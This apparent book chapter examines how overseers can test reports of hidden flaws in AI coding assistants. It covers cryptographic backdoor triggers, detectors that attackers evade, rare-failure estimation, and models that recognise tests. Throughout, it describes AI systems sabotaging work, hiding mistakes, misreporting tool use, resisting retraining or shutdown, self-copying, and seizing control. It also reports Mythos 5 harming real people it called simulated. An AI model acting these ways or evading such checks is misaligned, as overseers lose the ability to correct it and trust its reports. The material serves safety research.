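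The search can also raise false alarms, because many patterns of activations don't correspond to any text. An honest assistant might sabotage a project when its activations are in a state that no input could produce, which would be a mimic rather than a flaw. A search that allows arbitrarily large changes to the activations can force almost any output from almost any model, but a search limited to tiny changes may never reach the state that the real factors would cause. The overseer can make the result more informative by running the same search on similar models believed to be honest. If the suspect assistant misbehaves after much smaller changes than the others need, that is some evidence of a flaw, though much weaker evidence than a working trigger.

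False alarms matter less when developers use the method for repair. Training an assistant to behave well in impossible states may waste some effort or make it slightly less capable, but it doesn't involve a false accusation. The overseer still cannot directly check whether the repair has removed the RSA-2048 trigger.

Changing the network by hand has similar problems. If the assistant's weights contain a circuit for "if the factors appear, sabotage the project", a small edit might turn it into "sabotage the project". But an honest assistant might have a circuit that predicts how a dishonest colleague would act, and a small edit might make the assistant act that way. A flawed model's check for the factors could also be spread across its weights, so that no small edit would bypass it.

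Misbehavior may also leave no obvious sign in the activations. In December 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers could get harmful answers from models while making the activations look harmless to several types of detector. For detectors trained to recognize harmfulness, the attacks often cut the detection rate from 100% to zero. The lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested in 2026 also did poorly on models trained to conceal something, even without an attacker's help.

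Researchers could test such methods on this kind of trigger by using a number whose factors only one team knows. That team would multiply two large primes, keep the primes secret, and train a model to misbehave when its input contains them. A second team would get the model's weights and the product, and try to find or remove the flaw. The first team would then reveal the primes, and a few runs would show whether the second team had succeeded. Even if it had, the methods might not work as well on a flaw that nobody implanted.

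### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that whoever trains a model can implant a trigger that no efficient test of its behavior can detect, if certain standard cryptographic problems are hard. They also proved that, for some simple kinds of network, this result holds even when the tester has the weights and the training data.

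Cryptographers believe these problems are hard but haven't proved it. The part of the theorem about testers who have the weights relies partly on lattice problems, which also underlie much of the newer encryption. *Is RSA broken?* reports that by December 1, 2026, the new cryptographers' group had published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography. The part about testing behavior doesn't depend on lattice problems, so it could hold even if they turned out to be easy.

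The theorem is about detection, but a developer may be able to repair a model without detecting anything. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that this is sometimes possible when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Nobody knows of such a structure for honest summaries of coding work.

It also assumes that someone deliberately implants the trigger and carefully hides it, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. If an assistant learns to hide mistakes because its training rewarded summaries that looked successful, the conditions that bring out the flaw are probably common in its training data, which gives a search some chance of finding them. The factors of RSA-2048 can't have appeared in that data, so training can't have directly rewarded the assistant for misbehaving when it saw them.

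But a capable model might choose the condition itself. If training gave it an aim that its developers would reject, and enough caution to hide that aim, it could work out that a published factorization would be a safe signal. The trigger would then come from the model's reasoning, not from a special circuit in the weights. The theorem doesn't show that such a flaw is undetectable, because nothing in ordinary training is designed to hide it from every efficient test. The overseer might find the aim, or signs of the planning, without the factors. But this isn't guaranteed, and a model that knows about the overseer's methods might learn to evade them.

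The theorem applies more directly when an AI system helps train its successor, because the system could then implant a trigger deliberately. Developers can make this harder by limiting what the system may change and by having people or other trusted systems review its work. They can also record the code, data and random choices used in training, so that someone else can repeat the training and compare the results. Repeating all of a large model's training would cost about as much as the original run, so an overseer could probably afford to check only parts of it.

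## Estimating how often rare misbehavior occurs

Some misbehavior needs no special trigger, because an ordinary prompt can bring out a bad answer by chance once in thousands of tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for such answers with 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They used no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each request they took one answer in which the model always chose the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

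| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, even if 9,999 other answers to the same request were harmless. The model may therefore give harmful answers far less than three quarters of the time.

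False positives from the judge could also inflate these figures, but the low 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that such errors were rare, at least among that model's answers.

The useful number in a flaw report is how often a given prompt produces the behavior. If the reporter publishes that rate with the prompt, the model's settings, the judge and the sampling method, other people can recompute it. The estimate is then concrete evidence of the flaw, though weaker than a working trigger. An overseer who runs a trigger sees the assistant misbehave, while one who recomputes the rate learns only whether it matches the published rate within some margin of error.

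### Sampling from an altered model

Counting bad answers directly is expensive when they are rare. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and then correcting for the alteration. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *x* to the prompt, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the altered model does. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. After drawing *k* answers *x*₁, ..., *x*ₖ from the altered model, the overseer calculates

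estimated rate = (1/*k*) × the sum over all *k* answers of *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*).

If the altered model gives a harmful answer 200 times as often as the original model does, each occurrence counts as 1/200 in the estimate. On average, the estimate equals the original model's true rate of harmful answers, provided that the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

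Suppose the coding assistant hides its mistake in 0.1% of runs on some task, and an altered version does so in 20%. Suppose also that both versions hide mistakes in the same ways and in the same proportions. Every hit then has a weight of 0.1/20, or 0.005. In 500 runs of the altered version, the overseer can expect 100 hits, and 100 × 0.005/500 gives back the true rate of 0.1%. The number of hits varies by chance, so the estimate has a relative error of about

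√((1 − 0.2)/(0.2 × 500)) ≈ 9%.

The same calculation for 500 runs of the original gives about 140%, and the overseer would see no hidden mistakes 61% of the time. Direct sampling would need about 125,000 runs, 250 times as many, to match the 9%.

Angell and colleagues measured a saving of 10 to 20 times in practice, which is smaller than the ideal because the altered model doesn't misbehave in the same ways as the original. Suppose half of the assistant's hidden mistakes involve deleting a test and half involve a vague summary, so each occurs in 0.05% of runs. The altered version deletes tests in 20% of runs but writes vague summaries in only 0.01%. A deleted test then has a weight of 0.0025, and a vague summary has a weight of 5. In 500 runs, the overseer will probably see no vague summaries and estimate a rate of about 0.05%, half the true rate. About one time in twenty, a vague summary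 will turn up and the estimate will jump to about 1%, ten times too high. The method is right on average, but a typical estimate is too low, and it may be low only because the altered model rarely makes one of the kinds of mistake that the original makes.

Angell and colleagues made their altered models by recording the network's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, taking the difference between the two averages, and adding a multiple of that difference to the activity while the model was answering. If the multiple is too large, the altered model gives answers that the original would hardly ever write. The researchers therefore blended the altered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, and searched for the best settings. These steps require the model's weights, so outsiders can recompute such an estimate only for an open-weight model.

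Estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct answers. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, tested on 20 leading questions each, and it reduced sampling the most where the behavior was rarest. But 10,000 direct answers can't confirm a rate far below 1 in 10,000. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting direct answers.

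When another model reworded that request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training, the estimate rose to 0.15% for the worst version, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone. Even if the first figure is a thousand times too low, the rate for one wording is a poor predictor of the rate for another with nearly the same meaning.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid building an altered model by sampling only from the original. They periodically shift effort toward unfinished answers for which the model's internal activity suggests that a bad ending is likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to the questions instead of the answers. Its program learns which versions of a math problem a model tends to get wrong and draws more of those. For models that fail on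 between 0.01% and 0.1% of problems, its estimates have a relative error of about 1%.

### Reaching a rare outcome in steps

People who can only send prompts and read answers can use RARETRAP, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It reaches a rare outcome through a chain of less rare ones. Let *F*₁, *F*₂, ..., *Fₘ* be increasingly severe events, each of which includes all the later ones, with *Fₘ* as the outcome of interest. Then

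P(*Fₘ*) = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ | *F*₁) × ... × P(*Fₘ* | *Fₘ*₋₁).

Each factor can be large enough to measure with a modest number of prompts even when the product is tiny.

In one experiment, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 prompts, each built by a fixed formula from 200 random numbers. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens, which became the first threshold. They then made small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, keeping a change only if the new answer also passed the threshold, until they had a new set of 1,000. Repeating this process gave thresholds of 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens, each passed by a tenth of the answers in its set. In the last set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. It took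 3,700 queries, and the same number of prompts drawn directly would have produced only about one such answer.

The tests covered only excessively long and excessively repetitive output, which wastes computing power but doesn't show bad values. Such output also suits the method unusually well, because length comes in degrees and a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is a good starting point for finding one that produces 20,000. A judge could perhaps score the coding assistant's summaries by how evasive they are, so that the method could work toward outright concealment in the same way. A flaw that appears all at once, such as one triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, has no intermediate degrees to guide the search.

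The estimates also depend on where the prompts come from. The formula uses a second model's internal representation of its vocabulary to turn the random numbers into 40 tokens, which need not form a sensible request. Qwen3.8-27B fell into severe repetition on about 5% of prompts with one choice of second model and about 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their numbers as a common standard for comparing models, and say the numbers don't estimate how often users would see the behavior. They checked the method against direct sampling only for outcomes common enough to count.

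### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer about to release a model has to worry about queries that nobody has sent yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the danger by extrapolation. Every query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the bad behavior, and much of the risk often comes from the few queries where this chance is highest. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Results from the statistics of extreme values suggest that, for large *n*,

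−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*s*),

where *c* and *s* are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, and then read off *Q*(*n*) for a much larger number of queries.

Suppose an overseer tries 1,000 different threats on the coding assistant and finds the first two values below. Written as powers of ten, they are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so a tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The formula continues the pattern:

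| One threat in | Reaches an elicitation probability of |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

None of the 1,000 threats would be likely to produce a hidden mistake in a few runs, but according to the forecast, some of the next 100,000 might produce one fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Such forecasts are too rough to certify a rate, but they can distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion. About a third of the forecasts across their tests underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous direction to err.

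To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which misses answers that give the same instructions in different words. Importance sampling can replace that shortcut. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate the rate of harmful answers for 7,725 reworded requests. They then used 30% of the requests to predict the worst cases among the rest with good accuracy.

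The forecast assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Ordinary use may roughly fit this assumption, but attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and people give a more capable model new kinds of work.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI draws test queries from real use. The developer takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders count the misbehavior in these replies, and the developer uses the count to forecast misbehavior after release. Once the model is released, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

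Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The simulation was most useful when a rate changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next. For such changes in disallowed content, it predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It was less useful when rates changed little. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the simulation.

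The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They calculate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

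Replayed conversations also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested, and those signs might mask a flaw. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

A coding assistant's sessions are harder to replay than a chatbot's, because the assistant's next action depends on files and programs that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original session and to the code as it was at the time. A model used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance.

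Only OpenAI can recompute a forecast based on its private conversations, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still enough to identify the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. Outsiders can check more of a forecast like this, because anyone who can query the model can run the same conversations and apply the same graders. They are still at a disadvantage where graders also read the model's private reasoning.

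OpenAI says the method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

### What a rate certifies

An estimated rate applies to a specific prompt or distribution of prompts, and to a specific judge. *Lumos* (2025) describes how to turn such an estimate into a statistical certificate. The tester draws prompts independently from the distribution, counts the acceptable answers, and calculates an interval that contains the true rate with, for example, 95% confidence. If the coding assistant hides no mistakes in 1,000 randomly drawn tasks, the interval for its rate of hiding mistakes runs from zero to about 0.37%. An overseer can draw another 1,000 tasks and check whether the results are consistent with that interval.

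The certificate applies only within the distribution. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose the coding assistant is like this, and an overseer replays ten million tasks from 2026. The assistant reports every failed test, so the estimated rate of sabotage is close to zero. That estimate is correct for tasks from 2026. Replaying a billion more would make the overseer more confident in it, but wouldn't show how the assistant behaves in 2032.

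More efficient sampling doesn't help either. An altered version of the assistant might sabotage tasks from 2026, but the importance weights would correct the estimate back to the original assistant's sabotage rate on those tasks, which is near zero. Extrapolating from the worst of those tasks also fails if nothing about them resembles the condition that changes the assistant's behavior.

The overseer has to change the distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss models that behave well only in training, and note that the distribution must be "wide enough" to catch them. Suppose the test distribution gives every input at least 1/*K* of the probability that it will have in actual use. Then

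rate in use ≤ *K* × rate in the test.

If 1% of the test tasks are just like those users will send in 2032, *K* is 100 for that year. An assistant that sabotages all such tasks will have a sabotage rate of at least 1% in the test. To establish that an assistant will sabotage fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks in 2032, the overseer has to show that its rate in the test is below 1 in a million.

This works only if the overseer can write tasks that the assistant believes are really from 2032. *K* is also far too large for the inequality to be useful if the trigger is something testers can hardly ever produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

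Estimating extremely low rates requires methods other than sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs that occur on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. For the rarest outputs, methods that search for triggering inputs often find none and so estimate a rate of zero. Methods that extrapolate from the network's internal activity can still give a positive estimate, because they don't need to find a triggering input.

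An overseer who understood the model's weights could, in principle, estimate the probability of misbehavior without ever finding an input that causes it. For example, if the overseer could tell from the weights that the assistant sabotages a project only when the SHA-512 hash of some text is all zeros, they could put the chance at about 1 in 2^512 for each text. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes research toward estimates of this kind, which don't depend on running the model on particular inputs. Hilton considers methods that look inside the model more promising for this problem than methods that only observe its behavior. So far, the language models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have had one to four layers, while a model that writes software has dozens.

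## Situations that cannot be staged

Suppose the developer is considering letting the coding assistant run its own releases. The assistant would approve changes to its software, train its successor and hold the only passwords to the servers, so nobody could overrule it or revoke its access. Someone reports that an assistant with this much control would block every attempt to retrain it.

Nobody can estimate a failure rate here, because there are no cases anyone can sample. The developer could produce the trigger today, unlike the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody has found. But if the report is true, running the test would cause the disaster, because nobody could stop it.

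The developer could stage the handover and secretly keep a way to take back the passwords. That might be enough, because the assistant's behavior depends on what it believes. But the assistant could check, for example by locking out a staff member and seeing whether that person gets back in. To pass every such check, the developer would have to come close to handing over real control.

Models often suspect that they are being tested, even without checking. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so frequently said it was being tested.

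Some situations can also happen only once. If nobody can reverse the handover, there will be no second one to compare it with, and one observation is weak evidence of a tendency. An assistant that would abuse its control in 10% of such handovers would have a 90% chance of behaving well in the only one that happens. If it behaved badly, the overseer would find out too late to act.

Finally, the assistant may not yet have the abilities that the situation calls for. If it can't keep administrators out of a server, it won't do so in any test, even if it is disposed to. A more capable successor may have the same disposition and succeed.

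### The King Lear problem

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky calls one of these difficulties the King Lear problem. Shakespeare's Lear divides his kingdom among his daughters after asking them how much they love him. Two of them flatter him, receive the whole kingdom, and show their contempt once they hold power. Lear had observed them only while he was deciding what they would inherit.

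Developers decide whether to modify, shut down or release an AI system while they still have power over it. A system with aims of its own might behave well during this period to avoid retraining, and then behave differently once nobody could retrain it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this change a *treacherous turn*. It doesn't always require a plan. An assistant might follow instructions sincerely but have no settled disposition for a situation in which nobody can enforce them.

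Karnofsky compares the problem to the Volkswagen scandal. The company programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on the road and working out how the cheating device operated. An overseer can't safely run the equivalent of a road test on an AI that might take control, and may not understand its weights well enough to find the equivalent of the device.

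Good behavior under human control is evidence of good values only to the extent that a bad system would have behaved differently. An overseer might think there is a 10% chance that an assistant behaves well only while people control it. If such an assistant never slips, 1,000 clean tests leave the probability at 10%. If it slips in one test out of 1,000 on average, the same tests reduce it to about 4%, and 5,000 clean tests reduce it to less than 0.1%. Ordinary tests are therefore worth running, but they provide the least evidence about the systems that are best at hiding their flaws.

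### Smaller versions of the situation

An overseer can give the assistant control over something less important, such as approving changes to one minor program for a week, and see what it does with that much control. To apply the result to control of the whole company, the overseer has to assume that the assistant's tendency stays the same as the stakes rise, or changes in a way the smaller tests reveal.

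Tests of several sizes are better than tests of one size. If the assistant abuses its control in 1% of small tests, 3% of medium ones and 9% of large ones, the overseer has good reason to cancel the handover. A rate of zero in all three is less informative, because an assistant waiting for a real opportunity wouldn't abuse its control of a minor program.

*SysAdmin* (2026) distinguishes single unsanctioned acts in controlled settings from a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct a system or shut it down. A loss of control requires both strong abilities and the inclination to use them. A small test may reveal the inclination without showing how far the system could act on it.

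The UK AI Security Institute had a rare chance to compare simulations with a real event. In July 2026, during one of the institute's security evaluations, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation, and incorrectly described them as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how the institute tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 attempted the harmful final step in 60% of runs, and five other models did so at least occasionally. The simulations therefore reproduced a tendency that had already appeared in a real event. Nobody can check a simulated takeover in this way before a real one happens.

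When Opus 5 stopped, it mostly reasoned that the action would be harmful or outside its task, while Mythos 5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same disposition as Mythos 5 might overcome those obstacles, so the runs in which Mythos 5 stopped provide little reassurance.

Anthropic's later models did much better in these scenarios but were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognizing the test.

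In 2022, Karnofsky compared AI safety research to studying human medicine with only lab mice, because the AI systems of the time seldom deceived anyone. Deception by AI systems is no longer rare, but the comparison still applies to systems much more capable than today's, because researchers have to study current systems in their place.

### Asking the system what it would do

It is much easier to describe the handover to the assistant and ask what it would do, but the answer directly shows only how the assistant responds to a description. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) identifies two assumptions that connect such answers to behavior. The first is that a model's answers predict what it does as an agent, when software gives it tools and a stream of information. The second is that its behavior in one real situation predicts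 its behavior in another.

They illustrate the gap between a questionnaire and an agent's situation with a model that is about to be retired. In a questionnaire, the model reads that it will be retired and could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it would. An agent in the same position would get a workspace full of messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's new version. It would have to infer from the email that it was being retired and think of copying itself, without being asked whether it would.

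*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured this gap for robots. The benchmark has eleven tasks in which following an innocent instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one, a colleague asks a robot to put everything that needs cooling in the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for reagents. The study tested six models on each task in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Every setting included the information that revealed the hazard. If a model refused, the operator insisted up to three times.

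Models chose the harmful action in 14% of the chats and carried it out in 47% of the simulations. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. So a chat can predict one model's actions well and another's very badly, and the overseer can find out which only by letting the model act, which isn't possible for the handover.

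Across all settings, the models had pointed out the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe cases, so the failures weren't mainly due to ignorance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between what models predict and what they do as agents a "knowing-doing gap". Järviniemi and colleagues also found this gap when they re-created the July incident. Six of the seven models they compared often went ahead in situations where, when asked separately, they said that doing so would harm real people.

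Models' predictions about themselves are also largely generic. In experiments by Blandfort and Pawar, the average measured behavior of other models was the best predictor of a model's behavior. Its correlation of 0.53 was far higher than that of any of the model's own predictions. The largest models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's "I would not" should reassure nobody. But other models' behavior can't be used to predict what a model would do in the handover, because no model has been through one.

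Karnofsky suggests a partial workaround. If researchers could make sure an AI system never deceived them, they could ask it whether some *other* system would disempower people if it had the chance. This would remove the incentive to lie, but the answer's accuracy would depend on how well the honest system understood the other one.

### Predicting misbehavior from training data

An overseer who can't stage the trigger can still examine what might have caused the flaw. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a dataset would make a model misbehave before the model was trained on it. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions that combine 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. Each asks whether training a given model on a given dataset will increase a given misbehavior by a statistically significant amount,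 and by more than harmless training would.

To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions on each kind of misbehavior, with one bad option per question. They held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so every forecast was about a stronger model and unfamiliar data.

A forecasting method's score is the chance that it predicts a higher risk for a case in which misbehavior increased than for one in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models that simply read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models forecasting their own behavior scored 0.448, although this may be because the task is hard for weaker models, not because of a particular lack of self-knowledge.

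The method that worked best scored 0.801. It combines four numbers in a simple statistical formula:

- how often this kind of misbehavior increased in other training runs
- how consistently the data encourages it, as judged by AI models that inspect the dataset
- how strongly the data encourages misbehavior of any kind
- how often the model already chose the bad answers before training

This method was right 69.7% of the time on a set of cases in which misbehavior increased half the time. In the full test, misbehavior increased in about 22% of cases. If the method is right 70% of the time both when misbehavior increases and when it doesn't, a forecast of an increase raises the probability of one from 22% to about 40%, and a forecast of no increase lowers it to about 11%. These forecasts can help researchers decide which datasets to examine, but they are far from proof.

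For the handover, an overseer could ask whether the assistant's training encouraged it to seek control or resist correction. This doesn't require handing anything over. But the formula for predicting behavior from training data was fitted to cases in which the researchers could measure the result. Applying it to the handover assumes that the same signs in the data also predict behavior that nobody has measured.

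The behavior Chen and colleagues measured was only an answer to a multiple-choice question. When they used their forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, the resulting models usually gave fewer bad answers, but the benefit was unclear in longer, open-ended audits. They tested only one form of training, on datasets of 1,000 examples.

### Checking an argument step by step

An argument from all this evidence that the assistant is safe might be too long for the overseer to check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* to help people judge such arguments. One AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. Each round focuses on one disputed step, until the remaining question is small enough for a person to judge.

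Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human debaters and found what they call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of containing the error.

They illustrate this with the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. A quick test proves that it does, but suppose the dishonest debater denies it. A number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the range up to the square root at some number *X* and claims there is no factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without information about the factors. Splitting the ranges further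 produces many claims, nearly all of them true.

A judge could probably tell that this argument is suspicious, because factoring is known to be hard. But Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they used. The dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a plausible supporting claim without knowing whether it is true. An honest argument can be just as long and also depend on every step. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 at random finds it only 2% of the time.

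Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the attacker doesn't have to find the flaw. The first debater breaks the claim into parts, and the second gives each part a probability. The first must then show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, the second debater can give low probabilities and win. The price is that the method also rejects some true arguments, namely those that small changes in the probabilities would overturn. (A version with a mistaken definition of this condition had an error in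 its main theorem, which the team later corrected.)

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the attacker can either dispute one part of the defender's argument or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to single errors. Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are misrepresented. An attacker who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie, and ten independent picks would expose it about 95% of the time. If the defender says that only 50 papers support the claim, the attacker can win by pointing out that a single misrepresented paper could change the outcome.

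Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better if all it knows about people's judgment is the verdicts they give. The proof depends on people judging the smallest steps correctly.

The argument that the assistant would be safe after the handover may be sensitive to a single assumption. Its defender could present 66 favorable tests out of 99, but if people were in control during every test, all 66 depend on the assumption that good behavior under human control will continue without it. That assumption could be wrong even if every test result is right. The attacker should therefore object to it directly, and the defender would need support for it from outside those tests.

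### A reporter's record

The overseer can also consider who made the report. Suppose the reporter, a person or an AI system, has made 50 reports that the overseer could test, and 45 of them proved true. The same reporter now makes the report about the handover, which nobody can test.

If this report is like the other 50, it has about a 90% chance of being true. Because the record is short, the 95% confidence interval for the reporter's accuracy runs from 78% to 97%. Even 78% would be reason to take the report seriously.

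But the two kinds of report may differ. The reporter could try out a testable claim before sending it and learn from the five mistakes. Even an honest reporter has no comparable way to correct mistaken ideas about the handover. A dishonest reporter also has a reason to treat the reports differently, because nobody can catch a lie in the untestable one.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the reporter is strategic, meaning that 90% of its testable reports are true but only 10% of its untestable ones are. An honest reporter is right 90% of the time about both. Both types would be equally likely to produce the record of 45 out of 50, so the record leaves the 30% unchanged. The probability that the new report is true is then

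0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%.

The overseer can get better evidence from reports that seemed untestable at first but later became testable, such as one whose trigger was the factors of RSA-896. If nine out of ten such reports proved true, the interval would run from 55% to almost 100%. That is wide, but these ten reports are more relevant than the other 50. A strategic reporter could still do well on them by lying only about things it expects nobody will ever test, and the handover may be one of those things.

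Even with a good record, an assistant's silence about a dangerous handover isn't evidence that it would behave well in one.

### Acting without a witness

The overseer doesn't have to be sure that the report is true before taking precautions. Let *p* be the probability that it is true, *s* the chance that the situation will arise without a precaution, *H* the cost of the resulting harm, *e* the share of that harm the precaution would prevent, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Taking the precaution is worthwhile on average if

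*p* × *s* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose the developer chooses a limited handover in which staff can still revoke the assistant's access. There is a 5% chance that the assistant gains control that nobody can take back, which would cause $200 million in harm if the report is true. For $2 million, the developer can add an independent shutdown system that would prevent 80% of that harm. With *p* at 66%, the expected saving is about $5.3 million. The system is worth buying for any *p* above 25%, so people who disagree about the reporter's honesty may still agree on the precaution.

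One objection is that this rule rewards unfounded alarms. If the reporter claims that the harm would be $20 billion, the threshold for *p* falls from 25% to 0.25%. The reporter can easily name a larger number, and no test can expose the exaggeration. Someone who wants attention, or an AI system that wants to waste the overseer's money, would do better to submit an untestable report than a testable one.

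The same concern applies to risks to humanity in general. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Ben Garfinkel observes that people who study these risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyze. Someone first hearing of such a risk might reasonably give it a probability of about 10%, and if nobody can analyze it further, that guess may stand.

The objection is a good reason to be careful about the numbers, but ignoring every untestable report means setting *p* at zero, which is also a guess. The overseer can make the rule harder to exploit by estimating the harm independently and requiring some evidence besides the report. They can also favor precautions that protect against many possible flaws at once. Separate $2 million precautions for five hundred alarms would cost $1 billion, but one shutdown system might cover most of them.

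An AI system that reports a danger shouldn't choose the precaution either. If it reports that its successor would be dangerous and recommends canceling the successor, following that recommendation might give it what it wanted. The overseer can instead keep the successor and add the independent shutdown system.

### Whether the evidence will come in time

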